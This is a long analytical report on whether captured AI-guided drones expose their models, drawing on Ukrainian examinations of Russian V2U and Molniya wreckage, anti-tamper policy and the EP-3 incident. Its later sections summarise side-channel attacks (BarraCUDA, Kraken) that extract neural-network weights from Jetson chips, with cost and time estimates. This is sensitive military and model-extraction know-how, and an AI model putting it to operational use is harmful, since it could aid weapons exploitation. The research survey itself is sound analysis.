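The RQ-170 is a precedent for capturing a drone, but not for gaining white-box access to AI. No public source shows that it carried a learned model, or that Iran extracted one. Its known role was to collect images and other intelligence and send them to analysts elsewhere, so it had no obvious need to recognize targets on its own. Iran also captured it before neural networks became the standard method of image recognition. Even if Iran read every file on board, as Hajizadeh claimed, it would have reached only readable storage, the second of the five levels of possession.

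Some of Singer's reasons for doubting that Iran could exploit the drone would not apply to an AI model. Iran needed years, and suitable engines and materials, to turn a captured airframe into a flying copy, whereas a model file can be copied without a factory. If the owner has encrypted the file, the hard part is reading it, and Iran has not shown that it got past any encryption on the RQ-170. The drone also did not destroy itself. The engineer said that the Revolutionary Guard knew it might be rigged to do so, but that its men were too excited to stay away.

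The case is also a poor guide to how quickly a captor would benefit. Iran had one RQ-170, and Parsch puts the total built at 20 to 30, so Iran would have had few targets for any method of defeating the type. A captor facing daily launches of AI-guided munitions could put what it learned to use much sooner.

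## What investigators in Ukraine have recovered from AI-guided weapons

Ukraine has had much more to examine than Iran, which had a single RQ-170. In the spring of 2025, Russia was launching dozens of V2Us at Ukraine every day. Ukrainian investigators have since linked the same Nvidia computer to four types of Russian weapon, read stored files from at least two of them, and named the neural network that both reportedly use. Their public accounts do not report recovering the network's weights.

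### Who recovers and examines the wreckage

An attack drone that failed to explode can still go off and may be evidence of a crime, so several agencies can be involved in recovering it. After a drone attack on the Chernihiv region in April 2026, specialists measured raised radiation near the wreck of a drone that had carried a missile. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detects elevated radiation levels on wreckage of russian strike drone* (2026), the service worked with the army and the state emergency service to secure the missile's warhead and take it to a radioactive waste store. Laboratory analysis found depleted uranium, and the service opened a war-crimes investigation. Nothing suggests that this drone had AI on board, but many of the same agencies would probably handle an AI-guided one.

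Ukraine's military intelligence agency takes captured weapons apart and lists their foreign components on a public website, War & Sanctions. Army units also examine captured weapons themselves. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* reports that one unit examined a Russian drone with a small machine-vision module that apparently cost $120 to $150. The pilot only had to bring the drone near the target and lock on to it.

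Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defense ministry and posts under the name Flash, has inspected many of the AI drones in person. Much of what the public knows about them comes from his posts and interviews, so when several articles give the same detail, they are often repeating a single observation. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that Ukrainian military intelligence already classed the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon, but other sources had not confirmed this.

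### The count of 705 components

The War & Sanctions website is meant to cut off Russia's supply of parts. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Components in the aggressor’s weapon* covered 4,876 components from 170 weapons in June 2025. In it, the agency asks governments to ban the re-export of listed goods to Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

The database had grown to more than 5,350 components by January 2026, when Bondar used it. Bondar kept only those that came from unmanned aircraft and could support onboard AI. That left 118 sensors, 465 processors and 122 memory units, or 705 in all.

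The total of 705 counts parts rather than AI drones, and one drone can contain several of them. The sensors include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which steady any drone in flight, and the processors include every type that could in theory run AI software. Bondar cautions that such parts do not confirm that a drone was autonomous. The total also doesn't show whether the memory chips still held readable data when they were recovered, which a captor looking for a model would need to know.

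Ukrainian forces shot down a Shahed in Sumy Oblast in June 2025. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that military intelligence specialists found an infrared camera, a Jetson Orin computer, and parts from both the United States and Iran inside it. The find suggested that AI-guided Shaheds had arrived, but a chip alone proves little about how a drone was guided. In July 2026, Beskrestnov still called fully AI-guided Shaheds "only a matter of time" in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). The variant may have stayed rare, or its computer may have done something simpler than choosing targets.

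The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI for its large Orion drone that would help fly missions and interpret sensor data. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found many ordinary American components but not the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance. Captured Orions are therefore unlikely to contain any AI that Kronshtadt has built.

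### What the V2U examinations found

Ukrainian intelligence first noticed the V2U in September 2024, when cadets from a tank school posed with it at a public event in Kazan, Russia. According to Long War Journal, the drone's first known combat use came in February 2025, and the agency published a list of its components that June. The list included the Jetson Orin module and a 128-gigabyte drive, which the agency thinks holds the terrain images for navigation.

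Investigators also seem to have read some of the software. Hubina (2025), in *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield*, reports that Beskrestnov said the captured drones contained names for several versions of the V2U. One was the attack drone, another was a reconnaissance drone that had just appeared at the front, and a third was a courier drone for carrying supplies, which nobody had yet seen. Bondar attributes the evidence for the courier version to analysis of recovered software. If that is right, Ukraine learned about the courier drone from the files before it reached the battlefield.

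The reconnaissance version could be especially useful to a captor. Its designers replaced the warhead with extra batteries and added a parachute, so it is supposed to land in one piece. If it drifts across the front, a captor may recover its storage even when everything has worked, whereas an attack drone's storage is recoverable only if something goes wrong with the warhead.

#### The reported neural network

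Bondar reports that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector whose code and starting weights anyone can download. It works through an image in a single pass and proposes a large number of boxes. For each box it calculates a score o that the box contains any object at all, and scores c₁ to c_K for the K categories it has learned. Its confidence that the box contains an object of category k is

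s_k = o × c_k

If o is 0.9 and the score for "truck" is 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. The program discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, removes duplicates, and passes on the rest with their labels.

Knowing that a drone uses YOLOv5 gives a captor only gray-box access. White-box access also requires the trained weights, which are in the drone's model file. The standard public versions of YOLOv5 have between about 2 million and 87 million weights, so at two bytes per weight the file would be about 4 to 174 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a 128-gigabyte drive. Anyone who could read the drive could copy the model almost immediately.

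However, Bondar's description of the V2U's machine vision is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5. Bondar writes that the drone recognizes vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but YOLOv5 is designed to put objects into named categories. YOLOv5 also processes each image separately, so it cannot detect motion without another program.

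The V2U may use both methods, with YOLOv5 finding an object and a simpler tracker then following it by contrast and motion. Bondar may instead mean only that the network has no deeper understanding of what it labels. The method matters because a drone with only a contrast tracker might have no neural network to capture.

In May 2025, seven V2U drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel depot and a market. Assuming the drones had chosen civilian targets on their own, Long War Journal considered two explanations. The AI might have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers might have programmed it to attack both, since soldiers on each side often drive civilian vehicles. Watching the drones in action does not settle which explanation is right, but a list of the model's categories would have helped.

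The same list of the model's categories might explain why the V2U's wings come in different colors. Bondar suggests that the drones recognize each other by these colors and so keep formation without radio, but calls this an inference that nobody can confirm. If the model had a category for other V2Us, that would be strong evidence for her suggestion.

#### The changing radio link

Sources disagree about whether the V2U has a radio link, and the dates of the finds explain most of the disagreement. According to Bondar, V2Us from June and July 2025 had a modem for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had none. The change probably came slightly before October. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that Ukraine had found at least three without a modem, and OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in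 Ukraine* (2025) lists press reports from September 23 of a V2U that needed no communication channel.

At least some later drones again had a link to the operator. In February 2026 Beskrestnov found a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, which passes signals from drone to drone until they reach the operator, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026). Ukraine had therefore recovered three different communications arrangements in about nine months, and conclusions drawn from the first alone would have been wrong for the next two.

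### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 6, 2026

In 2026 Russia began putting the same kind of guidance into the Molniya, a much cheaper drone built largely from foam and plywood. The basic version originally cost about $300. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) recounts Beskrestnov's July 3 report that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board had hit a Ukrainian facility.

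Three days later a similar drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. It was one of about six in the air, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, gives the fullest account of the attack. Operators had programmed the drone to go to that gas station. Once it was close, it picked its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. On the way there, it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Bondar told the newspaper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI.

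The first signs of autonomy were indirect. The drones had no antennas, sent no signals and carried Nvidia Jetson computers. A drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain data needs a capable computer even if a person has chosen the exact point of impact in advance. DroneXL overlooks this when it argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson.

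The pattern of attacks is also inconclusive. According to DroneXL, the acting mayor of Zaporizhzhia told CNN that drones had hit local gas stations 54 times in just over three weeks of July. A detector trained on propane tanks could produce that pattern, but so could an operator with a list of addresses.

The stored code is better evidence. Ukrainian officials told Kramer they had found target types in it, which preset coordinates would not explain. The officials also saw terrain images, which suggests that the computer handled both navigation and targeting.

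It is less clear which drone the investigators read files from. Kramer says the unencrypted computer came from a drone used in the July 6 attack, but the wreckage that officials showed reporters came from two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If investigators read files from a drone that had exploded, detonation protects a model less well than a designer might hope. If the files came from the unexploded drones, the case shows only that investigators can read files from a drone that fails to explode.

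In July, TechRadar still described Russian use of the Jetson Orin in the Molniya as speculation. The Times then photographed the modules inside the two unexploded drones and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin.

### Two generations of Molniya

Bondar's April 2026 report describes the Molniya very differently. It says an operator chooses the target and locks on to it. The onboard computer then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it, and continues the attack if the radio link fails. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* describes the same lock-on feature, which Beskrestnov had seen in intercepted footage.

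These accounts probably describe two generations of the drone. Bondar wrote before Russia began testing AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. By then, Russia had been testing self-targeting on the V2U for months. Beskrestnov told Radio NV that the new Molniya system looked very similar to the V2U's and usually ran YOLOv5. The same cheap airframe can therefore contain either a simple tracker or a trained detector, and a captor has to examine the software to find out which.

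The reported target type also suggests that the developers trained the network further. YOLOv5's public weights cover 80 everyday categories, including people, cars and trucks, but not propane tanks. If the Zaporizhzhia drones used YOLOv5, they must have carried a retrained version, which Ukraine could not have obtained by downloading the public weights.

The source of the training images is uncertain. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality. Beskrestnov has said that Russia was using V2U flights to train its network. Both could be true if the developers used simulated images first and real ones later. But an attack drone without a modem cannot transmit its images before it explodes, so the real images would have to come from V2Us with a radio link or from reconnaissance versions that returned.

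### How far the investigators got

Kramer, Meduza, DroneXL and The Insider all report that investigators found terrain images, readable code and target types on the Zaporizhzhia drones. None reports that anyone copied the model's weights, ran the model on test images, or used the results to fool later drones. The Times report mentions only code, though DroneXL's summary of it describes code showing "a propane-tank classifier", which might suggest that investigators found the network itself. A program can keep its list of target types in a separate settings file, so investigators could have read the list without opening the model.

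The strongest public evidence from Ukraine shows that investigators could read the storage in captured weapons, but not that they gained white-box access to the AI. Because the storage was unencrypted, gaining that access may have taken little further work.

The absence of a public report is only weak evidence that nobody has copied the weights, because Ukraine would have good reasons not to announce it. Its military intelligence publishes thousands of component numbers because they help to trace suppliers, but a set of weights would not help with sanctions. An announcement would also give Russia a reason to replace the model.

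Secrecy is only a partial explanation, because Ukrainian officials told a newspaper that the computer had no encryption. That disclosure gave Russia most of the warning that silence would have prevented. The officials may have judged that Russia already knew, or that publicity about the chips was more useful than continued access. They may also have had no plan to use the model against later drones.

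Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces brought down AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia with two types of interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry. The same interceptors had accounted for 43 percent of all the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down in March 2026. As long as Ukraine has enough interceptors, it has less need to find images that fool the drones' AI model.

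### The S-71M and the Lancet

Public findings about other Russian weapons are less detailed. On August 12, 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin module in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile. The agency described the module only as a possible sign of AI. The Insider's account mentions markings on the hardware but no readable files, so the public evidence is limited to components.

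The Lancet has been in use much longer, and investigators know its hardware well. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* uses the hardware findings to argue for tighter control of sales by the parts' manufacturers. Most of what is known about the Lancet's AI comes from other sources. In an interview, a Lancet operator described a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, an AI system that the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, describes for its civilian drones. This suggests that the military and civilian products share software but does not show that they share weights.

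It is also unclear how much of the Lancet's AI is in the munition. In the attacks Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone finds the target, and a ground station sends the Lancet the target's coordinates and selected images. A captured Lancet might therefore contain pictures of one intended target, perhaps alongside a trained network. Ukrainian specialists who studied video of a Lancet attack on a sea drone doubted that the final approach was autonomous, because the maneuvers looked like those of a human pilot.

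### How many chances of recovery

The available figures for Russian drones cover different periods and do not all measure the same thing.

| Drone | Date | Reported number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | May 2025 | Up to 30 to 50 used a day | Long War Journal |
| Molniya-2 | September 2025 | About 2,200 launched in the month | Bondar |
| Lancet | September 2025 | About 400 launched in the month | Bondar |
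| Molniya, toward Zaporizhzhia | July 2026 | Up to 10 launched a day | Euromaidan Press |
| Molniya, all fronts | July 2026 | 30,000 shot down a month | NV |

The last number is Beskrestnov's and needs caution because it is more than 13 times the number of Molniya-2 launches that Bondar gives for September 2025. Production may have grown a great deal in ten months, and Beskrestnov counted every version of the Molniya, but the gap is still very large.

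Even at the lower figure, about 73 Molniya-2s a day flew toward Ukrainian positions. That gave Ukraine many chances to recover a Molniya but few, if any, to recover a trained detector, since the drones of that period mostly followed whatever target an operator had locked on to. The V2U figure is more relevant because all of those drones presumably carried some version of the AI. At 30 to 50 a day, Russia would have used 900 to 1,500 in a month.

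None of these figures includes the share of drones that came down intact, so a recovery rate cannot be calculated from them. A drone's condition depends heavily on how it comes down. An interceptor may smash the computer or set off the warhead, while a drone with a faulty fuse may slide to a stop in a field.

Ukraine recovers some drones whole. On September 16, 2025, it found an undamaged Geran-3, a jet-powered attack drone, in a cornfield, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone carrying camera* (2025). The drone had a camera and equipment for a live link, which suggests a human operator more than an onboard model. The two unexploded Molniyas from Zaporizhzhia are more useful examples because they were intact and came from a series with readable target code.

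### Ukrainian and Western drones in Russian hands

Russia has similar opportunities. Ukraine had put machine vision on some of its drones by March 2024, and Meduza reports that Ukraine has been testing drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets. Any that fail to explode land in Russian-controlled territory. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones also reportedly compare the ground with stored images, much as the V2U does, and they fly deep into Russia, where Ukraine has little hope of recovering a dud.

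The risk of capture is lower for Ukraine's AI-guided interceptors. An operator selects a Shahed and orders the attack, and the interceptor then recognizes the Shahed and steers into it. Most interceptions happen over land that Ukraine holds, so Ukraine should usually be able to collect the wreckage. How likely a model is to be captured depends on where the weapon flies as well as on how many the owner builds.

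The clearest Western case is the HX-2, a German strike drone. A photograph from February 2026 shows Russian forces with the remains of one, but does not show whether its computer survived or whether anyone could read it.

There is much less public evidence about Russian examinations of captured weapons than about Ukrainian ones. Ukrainian military intelligence describes its website as the world's only open database of foreign-made weapon components. Russia has no comparable reason to publish, since it is not running a sanctions campaign to stop other countries from selling parts to Ukraine. The public evidence therefore does not show whether Russian engineers have learned a lot from captured drones or almost nothing.

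### Sharing captured weapons with allies

A captor's allies may also benefit. Euromaidan Press's *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* reports that "Ukrainian and allied analysts" identified components in crashed V2Us. This suggests some cooperation, but the allies could have worked from photographs, as Nvidia did when it identified the computers from Zaporizhzhia.

If Ukraine had copied a model file from a Molniya, it could send the file to an ally in seconds, and the ally would have white-box access without needing the hardware. The accounts of the V2U and Molniya examinations do not mention such a transfer.

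Russia and Iran have a longer record of exchange. Iran showed captured American drones to Russian experts as early as 2011. Bondar reports that the two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025, and that Iran reportedly used Russian-built Geran-2 drones against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. Russia and Iran produce the Geran-2 themselves, so its transfer is not evidence that they share captured AI.

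Such transfers can still give others a chance to capture a weapon. A Russian drone that comes down in the Emirates can be studied there, whatever Russia does to guard its wreckage in Ukraine. Rostec, Russia's state defense conglomerate, has also offered the Molniya for export, showing it at an exhibition in Belarus in June 2026. If the export version ever carries the same model as the drones at Zaporizhzhia, an opponent could obtain it from one of Russia's customers or from a battlefield in another war.

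## Whether encryption and anti-tamper measures keep a captured model secret

The computers in the Zaporizhzhia Molniyas had no encryption, so they don't show whether protection works. An owner can protect a model with several anti-tamper measures, which block or delay a captor's attempts to read, copy or alter a weapon's technology. These can make the captor's work much slower and more expensive, but a drone that works alone must still be able to use its model without help from its owner.

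### Why the drone must be able to decrypt its own model

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. If k is the key, the developer scrambles the weights w and stores the result

c = E(w, k)

and the drone has to calculate

w = D(c, k)

before it can run the model f(x; w) on its first camera image. The owner of a laptop can memorize a password and type it in when needed. A drone has nobody aboard to do this, and a key sent by radio might not get through the jamming that the model is there to overcome. The drone must therefore take off either with both c and k or with w already decrypted in its memory. Everything needed to run the model is on board, and it may still be there when the drone comes down in a field.

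Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, does not solve this problem. It is far too slow for live video on a small computer. Its output is also encrypted, so the drone would need a key to decrypt the truck's location.

An encrypted model on a captured drone is harder to protect than an encrypted message because the drone may also contain the key, which someone who intercepts a message does not have. The owner has to hide both the key and the model's weights inside hardware that the captor can open.

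### What each measure protects and what it leaves open

Encrypted storage protects a drive while the power is off, because a captor who removes the drive and connects it to another computer finds only scrambled data. Encryption would have made the terrain images and target types at Zaporizhzhia harder to read. It doesn't protect files once the drone has started up and decrypted them for its own use, and it offers little protection if the key is on the same drive.

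Designers can therefore put the key in a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot read. The drive then works only with that processor. If the crash destroys the processor, the captor can't read the drive by buying a replacement processor, as would be possible if the drive were unencrypted. But a processor that survives still decrypts the model every time it starts. Giving each drone a different key stops a captor from using one stolen key to open the others, but all the drones carry the same model, so the captor needs to extract it only once.

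Secure boot is meant to stop a captor from installing a program that copies out the decrypted weights. At startup, the processor checks the software's digital signature and runs only what the owner has signed. Secure boot does not itself conceal anything, and it does not protect against flaws in the signed software, because the processor will run any program with a valid signature.

Another option is to keep the model, or its decryption key, only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The ground crew loads it before launch, and a crash that disconnects the battery wipes it. A drone that lands softly with its battery connected may still have the model in memory. If a brief loss of power restarts the computer in flight, the drone cannot reload the model and can no longer recognize targets.

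A drone can erase its data before it loses power. Mercury Systems combines encryption with rapid erasure, which makes sense because a computer can delete a short key much faster than it can overwrite a whole drive. Choosing when to erase is harder. Loss of contact cannot be the trigger because jamming also causes it, so the drone needs a sensor that detects a hard impact or an opened case. The sensor has to keep working after a crash, and it must not trigger erasure when a soldier drops the drone or changes a part.

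Erasure also has to work nearly every time. In the earlier example, 1 percent of lost drones came down with their storage intact, which gave an enemy who recovered 300 about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one of these. If erasure succeeds in a share q of the intact drones, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01(1 − q))³⁰⁰

With q at 90 percent, the chance falls to about 26 percent, but it is back to 95 percent after 3,000 recovered drones. These figures are illustrative and assume that failures are independent. A design fault that disabled erasure in every drone would be worse.

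Physical destruction is the oldest measure, but a loitering munition's warhead is not a reliable way to destroy its computer, because the drones that come down intact are mostly those whose warhead did not go off. A small separate charge beside the processor would be more reliable, but it adds weight and cost and gives ground crews another explosive to handle.

### Incomplete destruction aboard the EP-3 in 2001

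In theory, people aboard an aircraft can also destroy its secrets. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a plane that collects radio and radar signals. The damaged EP-3E landed with its crew of 24 at a Chinese airfield on Hainan Island. A team from the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, investigated what China could have learned. The Intercept made the team's report public in *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017).

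The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). One crew member thought they had only about 20 minutes after the pilot decided to land. They threw codebooks and two laptops out of a hatch, tore up papers by hand because there was no shredder, and stamped on other laptops or bent them over a chair. The fire ax was too blunt to be much use. They smashed the screens and controls of the signals equipment but not the tuners and processors, which were the most important parts. Only one of them had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill before.

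The investigators concluded that the crew had time to throw out everything sensitive, and they mainly blamed poor training. CBS News reported that they found no fault with the crew's performance and recommended regular destruction drills. China got all the data and software on the two most sensitive portable computers. Even so, the investigators rated the damage medium for tactical signals intelligence and low for US signals intelligence against China as a whole, and called these worst-case estimates. By July 2001 they had seen no change in Chinese communications that they could trace to the loss, though three months was a short time to judge.

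The investigators' comparison of encryption equipment with intelligence software is more useful for AI than the details of the destruction. The NSA designed its encryption machines on the assumption that an enemy would eventually capture some. Secrecy depended on the key, which users normally changed every day. The United States replaced nearly all the exposed keys within 15 hours, but a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users took almost two weeks. The intelligence software had no such protection. Its owners had relied on crews to destroy it, but the investigators found that the methods of destruction had not kept up with a time when capabilities "reside in software, not hardware."

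A target-recognition model is more like the intelligence software than like a key. A key can be replaced with another random number that works just as well, but replacing a model means training another and checking that it still recognizes tanks. The investigators recommended designing intelligence systems the way the NSA designed its encryption machines, so that losing the equipment would not mean losing the information. They thought encrypted laptops were a promising start. They were probably right about laptops, because a human user can keep the password separate from the machine, but an autonomous drone has no user to do this.

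### US anti-tamper policy

The main US directive, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" an opponent from exploiting critical technology. Its purpose is to hinder countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and alteration of the system. US policy therefore does not guarantee that the technology in a captured weapon will stay secret, but delay can be enough if the owner changes the technology before the captor finishes studying it.

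In a 2008 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon had no departmentwide direction for carrying out its anti-tamper policy and that program managers had trouble identifying what to protect. The 2015 directive replaced two memorandums from 1999 and 2001. GlobalSpec's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2020), a catalog entry, lists the December 2020 revision as current. The Air Force leads anti-tamper work for the whole department and issues technical guidance. Each service must arrange for its protections to be evaluated independently of the program that built the weapon.

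The directive covers only critical program information, which the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines as the elements of a capability that give US forces a technical advantage. The document lists "software algorithms" residing on a system as a possible example. It does not mention trained weights, but they would fit the definition if the advantage depended on them.

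Whether a program needs anti-tamper protection depends on cost, on how likely an opponent is to obtain the item, and on the consequence of compromise, meaning the military advantage lost and the time and resources needed to regain it. An opponent is about as likely to obtain an AI-guided loitering munition as any weapon, but the consequence may be low if the developers can train a replacement model quickly. Two program managers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar drones while following the same policy.

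The rules also call for similar protection wherever the same critical technology appears in more than one program. This matters for AI because a developer can put the same model in both an expensive missile and a cheap drone. A captor who wants the model will choose the drone if it is easier to open, and the missile's better protection will not keep the model secret.

Neither document lists the techniques a particular weapon must use. They show what the department expects of its programs but not how well any American drone would resist analysis in an enemy laboratory.

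### The cost problem for cheap drones

Under the policy, protection should be cost-effective, which is hard to judge for a weapon built to be lost. In a memorandum of January 29, 2026, on drones weighing 55 pounds or less, the Department of the Army (2026) told its commands that buying networked drones quickly and in large numbers "will require the Army to assume more cybersecurity risk." Small drones that never connect to a military network no longer need the usual security authorizations. Most of the memorandum is about protecting the Army's network from its drones. It also makes commanders responsible for protecting the data a drone stores, but it doesn't specify how or mention capture.

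Protection need not cost much per drone. Nvidia's Jetson modules already support secure boot and encrypted storage, so a developer who uses one has paid for the basic hardware. Suppose stronger protection, with tamper sensors, cost $30 a drone, a tenth of the original price of a basic Molniya. Protecting the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia launched in September 2025 would then have cost $66,000. A state can afford that to protect a model it values, though a commander who is short of drones might prefer to spend the money on 220 more basic Molniyas.

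Managing keys may be a bigger obstacle than the parts. Somebody has to create the keys, load them into thousands of processors and keep records. Soldiers who repair drones near the front swap computers between airframes, so a drone that won't start with an unfamiliar part is a nuisance. Small workshops that revise their software every few weeks also have little reason to slow down to sign and test it. The extra work falls on the people who build and fly the drones, while secrecy benefits everyone who uses the same model.

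The owner has to pay to protect every drone, but a captor can extract the model by defeating the protection on just one. This can still be very expensive if the protection is strong.

### BarraCUDA and the weights of a running chip

A captor who cannot read the stored model file can still try to learn the weights while the chip is using them. Horvath and colleagues did this with BarraCUDA, a side-channel attack on two Nvidia Jetson boards. The attack does not need to break the encryption, because the chip has to decrypt the model before running it. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results in steps, and each step slightly changes the electromagnetic field around the chip. The researchers recorded the field over a very large number of runs and could then work out which weight values best explained the changes.

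The researchers assumed that the attacker has complete physical access to the device and can open it and observe it while it processes many known inputs. They also assumed that the device's software has no exploitable flaws, and that the attacker knows the model's architecture and has an identical board to practice on. Someone who captured a Russian drone could meet most of these conditions, since Jetson boards are on general sale and specialists have already identified the V2U drone's network as YOLOv5. The condition they are most likely to fail to meet is having a working computer that accepts their images.

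Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, tested whether an attacker could also discover the architecture. They ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano and could easily identify each one from a single recording of the device's emissions. However, the attacker had to know that the network was one of the 15, which did not include YOLOv5. The researchers had also slowed the chip to 76 megahertz, less than a tenth of its top speed.

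BarraCUDA attacked a slightly altered version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million weights. Measurement took ten days on the older Jetson Nano, plus one or two days to align the recordings. On the Orin Nano, which belongs to the same generation as the modules found in Russian drones, measurement and alignment took about a day each. The analysis then took six minutes for each 16-bit weight from the Nano and five minutes for each 8-bit weight from the Orin Nano. Many computers can share the analysis.

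The researchers recovered only a small part of the network, not a usable copy of a model. They list 9,564 weights and other parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano, about 0.2 percent of the total. On the Orin Nano they list 316 from the first layer, or about 0.006 percent. These counts may be too high, because elsewhere the paper describes the experiment as extracting "a kernel", a single small filter, from the first two layers. The weights were also random rather than trained.

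Recovering weights beyond the first layer is much harder when they are 8-bit. In the first layer of the test network, each sum depends on one unknown weight, which has 256 (2⁸) possible values. In later layers, each sum depends on four weights at once, which gives about 4.3 billion (2³²) combinations. The researchers suggested ways to choose inputs so that only one weight counts at a time, but had not shown that these work in deeper layers. The 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano do not have this problem, because the attack can recover them one at a time. The team lacked the computing resources for a full extraction, but judged that a well-funded company or state could manage it.

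Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. The owner of a loitering munition cannot follow that advice, though it is reasonable for a camera in a locked cabinet. Designers can add shielding or noise, or change the order of the calculations from one run to the next. Some of these defenses slow the model down, which is a serious drawback in a drone that has to keep up with live video.

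### What Kraken added

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed for the first time that an attacker could recover weights from Tensor Cores, the units of a graphics processor that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Larger networks more often run on these units than on the general-purpose cores that BarraCUDA had targeted. Tensor Cores' emissions are harder to interpret because so many calculations happen together, which had been one reason to doubt that BarraCUDA would work on modern systems.

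The team recovered every weight in the first layer of a small two-layer network on an Orin Nano, using inputs they chose. They modeled the combined emissions of a group of calculations that use the same weight, whereas BarraCUDA had modeled one calculation at a time. This greatly reduced the number of recordings needed, even though the chip ran about 50 percent faster than in the earlier experiment.

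| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the chip | General-purpose cores | General-purpose cores | Tensor Cores |
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 | 288 |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | About 100,000 on average |

The last row exaggerates the improvement because it compares maximums with an average. BarraCUDA needed an average of about 300,000 recordings for 8-bit weights. *Kraken* also gives that figure, and reports its own average as 100,000 and its best case as about 10,000.

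The team also detected traces of a language model's weights from a desktop graphics card a meter away, behind glass. They said this was not yet a practical attack. Distance matters little for captured drones, since a captor can get as close as necessary.

The paper's point about fine-tuned models could matter more. Developers often adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. An attacker who has the public model then needs to extract only the additions. Consider a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, which has 1,048,576 weights. LoRA can represent the change to it with two thin tables of numbers, and if each table is 8 numbers wide, the additions come to

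8 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 16,384

or 1.6 percent of the layer. At five minutes a weight, one computer would need about 57 days for the additions and ten years for the whole layer.

LoRA is mainly used for large language models. Developers who retrain a detector such as YOLOv5 usually adjust all its weights, or keep the early layers unchanged and adjust the rest. A captor has this shortcut only if the developers left a large part of the network unchanged. Developers who do use LoRA may merge its additions into the original weights before installing the model, and the chip would then no longer process the small tables separately. *Kraken* did not test this kind of extraction on a fine-tuned model, and it still describes extracting every layer of a network as a challenging problem.

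### How long a whole model might take

The published rate allows a rough estimate for a whole drone model. If a network has N weights, each takes t minutes and m computers share the work, the analysis takes

T = N × t / m

The smallest standard version of YOLOv5 has about 1.9 million weights. At five minutes per weight, the analysis would take about 18 years on one computer, or less than seven days on 1,000. If a suitable computer rented for 50 cents an hour, the analysis would cost around $79,000, a small expense for a state but a large one for most hobbyists. The largest standard version, with about 87 million weights, would take the same 1,000 computers ten months.

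This is an extrapolation from a few hundred weights to nearly two million, and several things could break it:

- The processor may be dead. A side-channel attack needs a chip that can run the model again and again. If the only copy of the key was in the dead processor, a new one will not help.
- The five-minute rate comes from the first layer. If the captor cannot isolate single 8-bit weights deeper in the network, the number of possibilities for each guess rises by a factor of about 17 million.
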